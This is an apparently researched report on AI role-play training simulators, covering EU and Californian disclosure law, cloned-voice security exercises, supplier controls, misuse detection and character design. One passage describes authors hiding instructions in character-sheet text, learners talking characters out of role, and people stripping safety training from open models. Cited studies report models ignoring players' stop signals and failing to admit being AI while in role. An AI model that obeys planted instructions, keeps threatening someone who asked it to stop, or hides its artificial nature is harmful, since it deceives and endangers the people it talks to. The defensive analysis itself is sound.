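Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. A company that sells a simulator is a provider and the hospital that buys it is a deployer, but a hospital that builds its own is both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties of each but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

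| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | The fact is obvious, or the law authorizes the system for fighting crime | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, audio, images and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, minor alterations and authorized crime-fighting | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
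| Disclose deep fakes | Deployer | Authorized crime-fighting, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or fictional works | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later date for marking. That date has now passed, and the duty to inform people never had an extension.

Simulator companies need not tell students that they are talking to software if this is obvious, but the European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where "almost no doubt" remains. It accepts an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, but not realistic virtual reality avatars that some users could mistake for people. A simulated patient used in training could fall on either side, and adding a notice takes almost no effort, so companies have little reason to rely on the exception.

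The notice has to reach each new person by the start of their first interaction. Terms and conditions alone are not enough, and neither is a vague statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice will usually do, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as long, immersive conversations in which users may become distressed. Suicide-prevention training could well be one of these settings. Providers must also make sure that the system says what it is whenever somebody asks. Many of the models in *REALITYTEST* did not do this reliably while playing a role.

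Live output that nobody records may be exempt from the marking duty if marking is technically infeasible and users know the output is AI-generated. A simulator that saves sessions for a debrief can't use this exemption.

According to the European Commission, a deep fake can depict an invented person who could plausibly exist, provided the content is realistic and would falsely appear authentic to its audience. Denise's voice would probably not be a deep fake in a classroom where everyone knows what she is, but the same audio could be one in a support group. Only images, audio and video can be deep fakes, so a text-only version of Denise would not qualify, but the duty to inform people would still apply to the provider of the system that ran her.

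The crime-fighting exception covers AI undercover agents, so an EU police force with the necessary legal authority could run personas like Massive Blue's Overwatch without telling their targets. The exception would not cover a de-escalation trainer, because training officers is a different purpose.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A system that meets the disclosure rules can still be unlawful for other reasons. For example, the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education, so anyone offering a simulator that infers feelings from a student's voice needs legal advice as well as a label.

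### California's bot law

California's disclosure law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A person who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under this section. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that a bot here means an automated online account, and Epiq's *Not Even Bots Are Safe From California Law Makers* adds that the law exempts service providers of online platforms.

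A simulated patient in a closed course would rarely fall under this law. A copy of Denise that asked a support group for gifts might not either, since a gift is not obviously a purchase, though fraud laws could still apply.

AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have come closer to the European rule. It would have required bots to identify themselves before an interaction and to answer any question about their identity truthfully, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The bill stalled in committee that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

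California has other disclosure laws. Its AI Transparency Act requires visible and hidden disclosures in AI-generated content. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reports that the state moved the deadline to August 2, 2026. SB 243 applies to operators of companion chatbots and lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The legislature passed more bills on AI transparency and chatbots in August 2026, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), so anyone relying on the bot law should check its current text.

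### Security exercises in a cloned voice

Some training deceives people in order to teach them about deception. Suppose a hospital clones its chief executive's voice and phones finance staff without warning to see who would change a supplier's bank details at her request. This differs from withholding a plot event in a simulation, such as a patient's sudden collapse, because those learners know they are in a simulation.

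#### The case for calling unannounced

People who know about a deception can often spot it, as most of the romance-scam volunteers did once they learned that one partner was artificial. A finance officer who knows that a call is an exercise will probably check the request carefully, so the exercise reveals little about how the officer would handle a similar call on an ordinary workday.

An unannounced call also tests the hospital's procedures. It may show that the number for checking a request goes to voicemail, or that nobody knows where to report a suspicious call. The threat is serious enough to justify some kind of test. Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which an automated calling system extracted sensitive information at substantial rates, and other work in which people complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion.

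#### The case against

The employer is deceiving its own staff, and anyone who is fooled may feel humiliated in front of colleagues. In a hospital, this also puts patients at risk, because a nurse who has been fooled by a fake call from a senior doctor may hesitate to act on a real one.

Listeners in Bhatti's study could not tell synthetic voices from human ones, so staff should learn to verify a request however genuine the caller sounds. A cloned voice adds less to this lesson than it seems to, because staff can practise ringing back on a known number just as well after a call from a human actor.

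The experiments that Bhatti and colleagues cite measure who falls for a call, not whether being fooled makes people safer next time. To find out, an employer has to compare staff who have been through an unannounced exercise with staff who haven't. If 30% of staff normally comply and the exercise would cut this to 20% on a later call, the employer would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Calling 40 people in finance once can expose a broken procedure, but it can't show that the exercise taught them anything.

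#### Whether European law allows it

In the EU, an unannounced AI call seems very hard to reconcile with Article 50. The guidelines classify a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deep fake, so a cloned voice asking for money would surely count as one too. The deployer must disclose the deep fake by the time of first exposure, so disclosure after the call is too late. If the voice holds a live conversation, the provider's duty to inform people also applies.

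The guidelines list no exception for security exercises. The crime-fighting exception requires legal authorization, and the research exclusion covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Warning staff that some calls this autumn may be artificial probably isn't specific enough, because they still wouldn't know which ones. An employer that insists on surprising staff can have a human caller play the executive. This avoids Article 50, but the ethical objections and employment law still apply.

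California's bot law probably would not apply to a phone call about bank details, but an employer there would still need legal advice on call recording, impersonation and employment law.

#### Authorization, consent and follow-up

Most organizations should begin with an announced exercise. The trainer plays the cloned voice, says that it is a clone, and has everyone practise ending the call and ringing back. If an employer outside the EU still wants unannounced calls after legal advice, it should settle several things in writing first:

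- Authorization: a senior manager, the security team, the legal department and staff representatives approve the list of people to call, the dates and the script. Somebody outside the project can stop the exercise at any time.
- The voice: the executive consents to this particular use. Rowe's agreement ruled out messages to real staff, so the hospital could not borrow her clone for a security exercise.
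- The staff: people can join or decline the programme without penalty, even though they won't know when a call will come. The organizers leave out anybody on emergency duty or in a known personal crisis.
- The request: the caller never collects a real password, payment or patient record. The call ends as soon as the person agrees, refuses or starts to verify, and a sincere question about whether the caller is an AI gets a true answer.

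A person should explain the exercise immediately afterwards, before the employee warns colleagues or starts worrying about the money. The explanation should include how to check the next request. Managers should see group results without names. If staff think a mistake in an exercise will count against them, they may also keep quiet about a real one while the bank might still be able to stop the payment.

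## Controlling access and detecting misuse

A customer who intends to deceive somebody will ignore consent agreements and disclosure rules, so the supplier also needs controls that don't depend on the customer's cooperation. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave much the same advice to companies that sell tools for generating synthetic speech, video and text. It asked for "durable, built-in features" instead of optional ones that a third party can change or remove, and said that warning customers about misuse or telling them to make disclosures was "hardly sufficient".

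The FTC also suggested asking whether a tool needs to emulate a human at all. A simulated patient does, because students practise on it, but the tutor that explains their score afterwards does not. If the supplier gives the tutor an obviously synthetic voice, it has one fewer convincing voice to protect from misuse.

### Vetting customers

Before opening an account, a supplier can check that the applicant's organization exists, that the applicant works there, and that the planned use is training. For a nursing school, the supplier might ask for a description of the course and call the number on the school's website. These checks mainly stop people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone who wants to run a fake patient for a weekend and then abandon the account.

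Customer vetting works less well against people who can pass as a legitimate organization. They can register a company, apply in their employer's name without its knowledge, or get access from a customer that has already been approved. Vetting also doesn't stop a genuine police department from buying a de-escalation trainer and later using its characters in undercover work. A contract that lists the permitted uses gives the supplier grounds to act against other uses, but the supplier still has to detect them.

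Strict checks also put off small customers. A volunteer crisis line may have nobody to fill in the forms, and a free plan like Synthesia's is hard to offer if staff must examine every applicant. It makes sense for suppliers to vet customers in proportion to the features they will get. A text-only simulated patient with a stock personality adds little to what a public chatbot can do, so a working email address may be enough. Before customers can upload a voice sample or connect a character to the telephone network, the supplier should know who they are and how to reach them.

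### Limiting who can write a character

Students talk to a simulator's characters, tutors adjust them, and only a few authors need to create new ones. If the software gives each group only the rights it needs, somebody with a stolen tutor's password could make a character older or angrier but could not change its voice or name it after a real patient. The software can also require a second person to approve any new voice and any character based on a real person.

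Free text is the weak point in access controls. An author who may edit only the medical history can hide instructions in it, and the language model may follow them because it reads the whole character sheet together. A learner can also try to talk the character into another role. Suppliers can limit the damage by keeping the voice and the disclosure notice in the software's settings, where text in the sheet cannot change them. Approval by a second person fails if both people are dishonest or, probably more often, if the second person approves without reading.

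### Keeping characters inside the platform

When a character runs only on the supplier's servers, the customer receives its words, sound and pictures but not the voice model. The character sheet is harder to protect because a learner may get the character to recite it. Suppliers should assume sheets will leak and keep passwords and real patients' details out of them.

Blocking export stops an authorized user from leaving with a working character. But customers can have good reasons to export material. A school that changes supplier will want the cases its teachers wrote, and an auditor will want to read them. Suppliers also make money when customers can't easily leave, so a buyer can reasonably be suspicious when one presents a ban on all exports as a safety measure. The supplier could release the teaching text and keep back the voice models, faces and other people's recordings. That would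 satisfy most customers, and withholding the text would do little to prevent impersonation because an impersonator could easily replace it.

Blocking simulated characters from contacting anyone outside the course is probably the most useful way to protect strangers. A character that can place calls, send messages or join video meetings can reach people who never enrolled, and few courses need this ability. If a course uses real telephones, the platform can restrict calls to numbers that learners have registered.

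Someone could still hold a phone to a loudspeaker or route the sound through another program. But they would usually have to set up and attend each conversation, which removes much of the labour saving that attracts scammers to automated characters. A supplier that lets customers connect characters to their own software gives up most of this protection, because it can no longer see where the replies go.

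### StagePilot and restricted release

Some systems are so sensitive that their developers don't offer them to the public. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of online grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to exploit the child sexually. The developers intend it for supervised lessons that help teenagers recognize grooming. In the experiments, software played both the adult and the teenager, while a separately trained planner chose which stage of grooming came next.

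An and colleagues withhold the full code, the model, the prompts and the dataset. Trusted researchers and institutions can get access for research or education after an identity check. Everyone else will get a selection of code and data without the sensitive material. The paper also omits details needed to rebuild the system.

#### What the restriction protects

The withheld parts seem to matter. The simulated adult reached the final stage in 14 of 100 conversations when it had only a written prompt, and in 95 with the best version of the planner. Four professionals in online safety and law enforcement reviewed excerpts and recognized important patterns from real cases, but found the simulated adult less adaptable than real offenders and the timescale compressed. Since software also played the teenager, these results don't show how a real child would respond, but they are a good reason not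 to publish the planner.

The restriction would only delay a capable programmer, because StagePilot uses a small language model from 2023 that anyone can download, and An and colleagues trained the planner on chat logs that already existed. It would give more protection against people who could run a finished program but not build one, and there are presumably many more of them.

#### What other researchers lose

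Outsiders cannot properly check the work. Two commercial language models labelled the old chat logs by stage, and An and colleagues kept only the lines with consistent labels, about 60% of the 1.1 million lines. The discarded lines may well be the ambiguous ones, which teenagers would most need help with, but another team would need the labelled data to check this. Researchers who build software to detect grooming also lose a source of test material, and schools cannot compare the simulator with an ordinary lesson.

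The restriction still seems right for now. Children would suffer from any misuse, and the benefit is unproven because An and colleagues have not tested whether StagePilot teaches teenagers anything. If a trial showed that it helped them resist grooming, withholding it would do much more harm.

Someone who passes an identity check could still misuse their copy of the system or fail to keep it secure. The team could reduce both risks by keeping the system on its own servers and running other researchers' tests there. This would be slower for everyone and would let the original team control who gets to criticize the system, so an independent university or safety organization might be a better host.

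### Logging and reviewing sessions

Once customers are using the characters, the supplier needs records to find misuse that the earlier controls missed. The most useful records show who created or edited a character, which version ran, which account started it, and where the output went. They help an investigator trace a complaint without reading anybody's conversation. They don't help if a customer has copied the character elsewhere, and if someone misuses a stolen account, the misuse looks like the work of the account's owner.

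Training and misuse usually differ more in who a simulated character talks to than in what it says. A simulated scammer in a bank's fraud course is supposed to sound like a scammer, so its words are of limited use in detecting misuse. A character that suddenly starts talking to hundreds of unregistered people at night deserves attention, even if everything it says is polite.

#### An illustration with 10,000 sessions

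As an invented example, suppose a supplier uses software to look for misuse in 10,000 sessions, 10 of which are misuse. The software catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions.

| | Misuse | Ordinary training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 200 | About 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,790 | About 9,791 |

Only 9 of about 209 flags, or roughly 4%, are correct. As with the clinic's callers, errors on the ordinary cases far outnumber the rare cases, because here there are almost a thousand ordinary cases for each rare one.

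If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the supplier needs about 35 hours of staff time for every 10,000 sessions. Reviewers will also find it hard to stay attentive, because there are about 22 false alarms for each real case, and someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 96% of the time. The supplier could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by mixing in a few known examples of misuse.

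In about 200 of these reviews, a stranger reads an ordinary learner's session. The learner may have handled the conversation badly, or mentioned a suicide in their own family while practising with a suicidal character. Learners may practise less freely if they expect someone to read their sessions. The supplier should therefore tell them beforehand who can read a session and why. Reviewers should at first see only the flagged passage, without the learner's name, and should not share their impressions with the people who grade the course. An automatic flag alone should never suspend a learner, since 24 in 25 flags are wrong.

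#### Getting fewer false alarms

A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms but would normally miss more misuse. A second check on the flagged sessions can do better. If it also catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate sessions, about 8 real cases and 4 false alarms remain, so two flags in three are real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that both read the transcript will probably misjudge the same unusual lessons, so the second check should use other evidence, such as where the output went.

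Grouping flags by account can help even more. Suppose the 10,000 sessions come from 1,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and all the misuse comes from one account. If staff review only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly catch that account and, on average, review about one account with no misuse.

In practice, some courses set off more false alarms than others. A course on domestic abuse might trigger the detection software in nearly every session, so staff should be able to mark a course as reviewed. A patient operator can also spread misuse over many accounts to avoid detection, which is one reason to vet customers.

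The supplier and buyer should agree on how long to keep each kind of record. A nurse may report a suspicious call months after the school has deleted its recordings. One option is to keep records of edits, logins and outgoing connections for a year, but conversations for only a few weeks. The supplier could then investigate some late complaints without storing a large archive of learners' voices.

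### Suspension and incident reporting

A supplier that finds likely misuse can first stop the character and its outgoing connections, then decide about the account. This protects strangers quickly and lets a hospital's other courses continue. If the supplier confirms that the customer misused the system, it should close the account, cancel any access keys and disable voices the customer created. These steps don't remove recordings already in circulation, as Synthesia found after its bans, and a determined customer may come back under another name. Honest customers need a quick appeal, because a suspension in the week before an examination can do real harm.

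Many of the people best placed to notice misuse have no account with the supplier. Members of the cancer support group could notice that something was wrong with Denise, but they would not know which company had made her. A supplier can at least offer a public reporting form that accepts a recording, a screenshot or a phone number, and doesn't require the reporter to prove that the voice is artificial. It can then search its records for the character.

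*Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley, recommends that companies prepare procedures for complaints about unauthorized synthetic media and watch for impersonation of themselves and their staff. A hospital that buys a simulator needs both, since outsiders may complain about the simulator's characters and someone may use a copied voice to pose as one of the hospital's doctors.

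After a confirmed incident, the supplier should tell the person imitated, the people deceived if it can identify them, and the customer whose material leaked. It should send the first report before the investigation is finished, because a bank may be able to stop a payment if told within hours. Suppliers have a reason to keep incidents quiet, so buyers should put a notification deadline in the contract.

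### What the FTC has done since 2023

In its 2023 advice, the FTC warned that the law could apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception was not its intended or only purpose. The agency has since acted firmly against impersonators but backed away from holding toolmakers responsible.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in effect since April 1, 2024, prohibits people from posing as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either. The agency can seek civil penalties from violators, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Highlights Its Work Enforcing the Relatively New Impersonation Rule*. The rule would cover a character that phones people and claims to be from their bank, but it would not seem to cover an invented patient in a support group, who impersonates no business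 or government.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending its rule on impersonating government and businesses to cover the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to prohibit companies, including AI platforms, from supplying goods or services that they know or have reason to know someone is using for harmful impersonation. Of the two, the prohibition would have mattered more to simulator suppliers, but the FTC decided not to proceed with it "at this time" when it announced a January 2025 hearing on protecting individuals. In September 2026 the agency still referred to it as a rule on impersonating government and businesses.

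#### The Rytr case

The FTC also reversed itself on Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. In December 2024 the agency approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, but it set the settlement aside a year later, as MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025) reported.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for deception by its customers:

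- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to break the law against unfair or deceptive practices.

A training simulator has an obvious legitimate use, so by this reasoning it is unlikely to be inherently deceptive. A supplier is at greater legal risk if it leaves a simulated patient running after receiving credible reports that a customer is using it to phone pensioners. Heavy use alone would probably not be enough. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC objected that the original complaint had not linked those numbers to knowledge of unlawful use.

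This gives suppliers some incentive not to monitor sessions, because a company that does is more likely to learn something it must act on. The words "reason to know" make deliberate ignorance risky, though, and few hospitals would choose a supplier that practised it.

The FTC's 2023 advice is still sensible engineering, but suppliers should not read it as a guide to current enforcement. It dates from Lina Khan's time as head of the agency, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the FTC later removed at least three other AI posts from that period.

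#### Enforcement so far

In its first year under the rule, the FTC brought five cases and shut down 13 websites that impersonated the agency. By late October 2026, it had removed 19 such sites and obtained more than $80 million for consumers, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). That is far less than the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to imposter scams in 2025 alone, which was nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026). The 2025 total covers imposters of every kind and does not show how many used AI.

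Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that the agency is considering action against online platforms whose ad-optimization practices may help impersonation scams spread. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes an accusation that search engines, social media and marketplaces profit from this optimization whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. The FTC has not proposed specific changes. Targeting distribution seems reasonable, given how widely Venezuelan state television spread a mediocre avatar video, but it would not affect a character that contacts people privately.

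### Characters rebuilt on open models

A supplier's controls don't apply to a character that somebody builds on an openly available model and runs on their own computer. There is no account to vet or suspend, and nobody else has a log. The model may have some safeguards of its own. An and colleagues found that their simple prompts often failed because of safety training, but anyone with a copy of the model can try to remove that training.

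Building such a character is not especially hard. An open model has passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, and the model in the Finnish test wrote its own role prompt. A supplier that restricts access to Denise's character sheet therefore cannot stop someone from inventing a similar patient. It can still withhold the actor's voice, the learners' recordings and a ready-made telephone connection.

Protection against a rebuilt character has to come from the people and services it contacts. A bank can refuse to change payment details until it has called back on a known number, and a support group's moderators can warn members about requests for money. The FTC's impersonation rule also applies whichever model a fraudster uses, but enforcing it requires finding the fraudster.

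## Writing distressed, hostile and abusive characters

Access controls keep strangers away from a suicidal or abusive character, but learners need to hear what it says. Scenario writers therefore have to decide which distressing speech to include. Such speech is intended difficult content if they chose it to serve a learning aim, and unintended harmful output if the scenario did not call for it.

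Whether an offensive remark belongs in a simulation depends on the scenario as well as the words. "Where are you really from?" may be the point of a lesson on racist patients, but it is a fault if it comes from a simulated patient with diabetes who wasn't written as prejudiced. For each difficult line, a scenario writer can ask whether the learner needs to hear it to practise the skill.

### Three hard scenarios

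#### A racist patient

The learner practises recognizing prejudice, responding to it and continuing to provide care. The training videos in *Anti-Black racism in clinical supervision* show a white patient who repeatedly questions a Black physician's credentials, implies that she is a "diversity" recruit and asks for a doctor he can relate to. A patient can do all of this without using a slur, and the physician still has to deal with it.

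Staff hear slurs at work, so a course may have good reason to include one. The scenario's writer should then specify which slur the character says and when. Telling a model to "be racist" lets the model choose the insult, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the writer intended it.

The writer of a prejudiced character must also decide whom the character targets. *Responding to Families Who Express Biases* describes a workshop in which actors played sick children's relatives who discriminated against hospital staff. The organizers adapted the biased language because they did not want any participant to feel directly targeted. A simulator usually has too little information about its learners to do this, but the writer can have the character object to an invented colleague. The learner can then practise defending a colleague, but not responding as the target.

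#### A caller with suicidal thoughts

A crisis-line volunteer has to find out how close a caller is to attempting suicide, and asking directly is part of the skill. The writer of a simulated caller therefore can't leave the whole subject vague. When the volunteer asks about a plan, a caller who has prepared for suicide must answer differently from one who has only thought about it.

A simulated suicidal caller doesn't need to name a method. The caller can say they have what they need at home, and the volunteer can still ask them to give it to somebody else. More detail would teach the volunteer little about listening and might harm a learner who has had suicidal thoughts. The call can also end without an attempt, since hearing one doesn't give the volunteer practice in assessing risk.

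#### A child who discloses abuse

People who interview children about suspected abuse need practice with reluctance and uncertainty more than with graphic detail. *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children* describes a simulator in which police officers practice interviewing 16 simulated children, aged four or six. Half of the children cry, and the rest are calm. Only half of their stories include abuse, so an interviewer who assumes that a child was abused will often be wrong.

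Each simulated child has fixed memories. A trained operator classifies the interviewer's question. The software then plays a video answer, chosen using probabilities from studies of how real children respond to that type of question. According to *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation*, an open question is likely to bring out a relevant or neutral detail.

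*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* shows how hard a child's reluctance alone can make an interview. When a language model acted as the interviewer, the simulated children often answered "I don't know" or changed the subject, and the model mostly failed to follow up. A learner needs to hear that reluctance, and then a detail or two in response to a good question, but the simulation can leave out descriptions of sexual acts. The children's answers are video clips, so no language model has to compose a child's account of sexual abuse. That seems the right choice for this scenario, even if it makes the conversation stiffer.

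### Ways to control a character

#### Instructions alone

The simplest method is to describe the behaviour on the character sheet and rely on the model to follow it. For example, one patient in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* had instructions to respond hesitantly to encouragement and suggested solutions. This often works, but it is a weak way to enforce limits on a character's behaviour.

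*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as the antagonist in a game. The instructions required each model to remain menacing, stay in character, keep the intensity appropriate and respect the player's safety signals. Software simulated a wide range of plausible players in 240 eight-turn conversations with each model. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4, overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake, breaking character in 73% of conversations, mostly when players used controls outside the story or stepped out of the role-play themselves.

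These rates overstate what ordinary learners would encounter, because they come from a search designed to find failures. Of the two mistakes, it is worse for a character to keep threatening a learner who has asked it to stop, which may do real harm, than to drop its role too early, which wastes a few minutes. This is another reason for the software, not the model, to handle a pause or stop button.

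#### Case files and difficulty levels

A fixed case file limits what a character can claim but not how it behaves, so a simulated relative with an accurate file might still be far too polite or far too cruel.

Difficulty levels let an author adjust the behaviour separately. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which describes simulated patients for training AI clinicians, uses three levels of concealment. At the first, the patient reveals the information after one direct question. At the third, the patient keeps up a deception over several turns and deflects even direct questions until the clinician has probed persistently and with empathy. Such levels would also suit human learners, but an author should grade secrecy and abuse separately, because a frightened patient may hide a great deal without being abusive.

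#### Information that depends on trust

A difficulty level applies to everything the character knows, but real clients discuss some subjects freely and guard others. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated therapy client with a separate trust threshold for each guarded fact. The client's trust score runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. The client may mention poor sleep almost at once but reveal a childhood rejection only when trust is high. After each exchange, a language model judges how the therapist's behaviour affected the client and moves the score by 0.25 for a slight change or 0.5 for a significant one.

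Suppose a memory has a threshold of 3.5. Starting from 2.5, the therapist needs four slight gains of 0.25 each to reach it. If one dismissive remark lowers the score by 0.5, the therapist needs six. This matches the finding from real counselling that people usually gain trust in small steps and lose it in larger ones.

If the therapist asks about the memory too early, PatientAct's client resists in one of seven ways, such as giving very short answers, changing the subject or becoming defensive. Ten annotators with psychology backgrounds, who didn't know which simulator was which, rated PatientAct's resistance 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for the best of three earlier simulators.

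When one version put the whole profile into the model's instructions, the rating for resistance fell to 2.78. Keeping a secret out of the prompt until the simulated client is ready to share it seems to work better than giving the model the secret and telling it to wait.

### The child helpline trainer

A rule-based planner also tracks what the character believes and wants. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) combined such a planner with a language model in Lilobot, a simulated child who has contacted a helpline about bullying. They developed it with support from De Kindertelefoon, the Dutch children's helpline.

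The planner uses a beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) approach. The child might believe that the volunteer can be trusted, and might want the volunteer to call the school. An intention is what the child is currently set on doing. The volunteer must work through five phases: building rapport, clarifying the story, agreeing on a goal, working towards it and closing the conversation. If the volunteer skips ahead, for example by proposing a solution before showing empathy, the child may leave.

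When a volunteer types "How does that make you feel?", the system works as follows:

1. Software searches more than 2,000 labelled messages for the most similar ones and puts them in a prompt. The language model uses them to classify the message as a question about feelings.
2. The planner raises the child's belief that the volunteer can be trusted.
3. Given the child's beliefs and desires, the planner selects a type of answer with four sample replies, such as "It makes me sad... I really don't know what to do."
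4. The language model writes a new reply with a similar tone and structure.

The language model writes the child's words but can't change whether the child trusts the volunteer. If a message fits none of the known types, though, the model improvises a reply in the child's voice without any samples to follow. The older version, which had no language model, would repeat something like "I want you to call my school", which was safe but often made no sense. Authors who use this design should review the improvised replies first, since the planner has the least control over them.

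#### How well it worked

Al Owayyed and colleagues first tested the parts separately. The language model identified all 14 meanings in 12 test messages, while the older system identified 12 and four human coders identified a median of 13. The coders also rated the model's replies 6.30 out of 7 and the prewritten ones 6.28. But the coders were students and graduates in medicine and computer science, not counsellors, and they agreed poorly with one another, so this is only modest evidence of quality.

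Next, 37 people recruited online talked to both versions for 15 minutes each. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the new version higher for human-like behaviour (0.79 against 0.35, p = 0.04) and reported a better attitude towards it (0.86 against 0.13, p = 0.02). The differences in natural behaviour and engagement could have been due to chance. Twenty-six of the 37 preferred the new version.

The experiment shows that a language model can make a scripted child more believable, but not that the planner made the language model safer or a better teacher, because nobody talked to a version that had only instructions and the researchers did not measure what participants learned. It is still reasonable to argue for the planner because an author can read and check its rules before any learner arrives, but somebody has to write those rules for every new kind of conversation.

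### Characters too mild to teach anything

A character that is too pleasant can also serve a learner poorly. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, but many training scenarios need a character who is unhelpful and dishonest.

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 from each of four moral types. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated each one from 1 to 5.

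| Moral type | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | Virtuous and selfless | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Means well but has faults or uses questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Puts own interests first and manipulates others | 2.71 |
| Villain | Actively tries to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

A character's score is S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T, where D is the sum of the inconsistency ratings, M is the worst rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and has two inconsistencies, rated 4 and 3, scores 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6, which is about the average for a villain.

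Most of the decline occurs between flawed characters and egoists, before characters become outright villains. This is a problem for training simulators, which seldom need a villain but often need an egoist, such as a suspect who lies or a controlling partner who charms the nurse.

The models also tended to replace manipulation with shouting. In a scene where two scheming rulers were meant to test each other with hints and flattery, Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and shove each other, while GLM-4.6, the best model at villains, wrote a tense exchange of provocations. A trainee who practised on Claude's version would learn to handle rage but not deceit. General ability was a poor predictor of skill at playing villains, since Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard but 16th of 18 in these roles.

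Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but their figures suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. The penalty was slightly higher for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), so some characters may be harder to play for other reasons.

#### Results from newer models

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found the same weakness in five newer open models, including DeepSeek-v3.2. All five played immoral characters significantly worse than moral ones, in both single interviews and longer scenes. It made little difference whether a character was famous or newly invented, or whether the profile was written as a form or a story.

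A more direct test of the explanation compared OLMo 3.1 before and after preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people like. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points on a 100-point scale. Faithfulness to the profile fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral characters and rose slightly for moral ones. Preference training therefore seems to make the problem worse, but a gap existed before it.

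The models' faithfulness to a character fell most when the character's goals and morals were bad, and much less when only the personality was unpleasant. Jun and colleagues partly corrected this by comparing the model's next-word predictions with and without the immoral parts of the profile, then amplifying the difference. In Qwen3-8B, faithfulness for immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, but the share of their lines that a safety checker flagged also rose, from 0.30% to 0.69%. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities, so it suits developers who run an open model better than those who use a closed one.

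None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. A buyer can learn more by asking the manipulative character in the supplier's simulator a few hard questions than by reading any of the rankings.

### A simulated patient who drifted towards severe depression

A chatbot erred in the other direction in a study at the University of Tübingen in Germany. For *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote three fictional patients with mild, moderate and severe depression and different degrees of suicidality. GPT-4 played them in 20-minute typed conversations in German, and 135 medical students then diagnosed them.

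Two experts examined 778 of the chatbot's answers and found that 725, or 93%, matched the question and the script. The 53 that did not match came from 23 conversations, so a student would have met more than two of them per conversation on average. The average across all 135 conversations was probably lower, because the researchers had picked ones in which students got the diagnosis wrong.

Of 34 misleading answers that the experts analysed, 33 made the patient seem more depressed than the script intended. Holderried and colleagues suspect that the model associates typical depression with more symptoms, and that negative wording in the script, such as "decreased energy", added to the exaggeration. They recommend neutral headings such as "energy", followed by a clear statement of whether the symptom is present. The chatbot also confused past and present symptoms, which a timeline in the script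 should help prevent.

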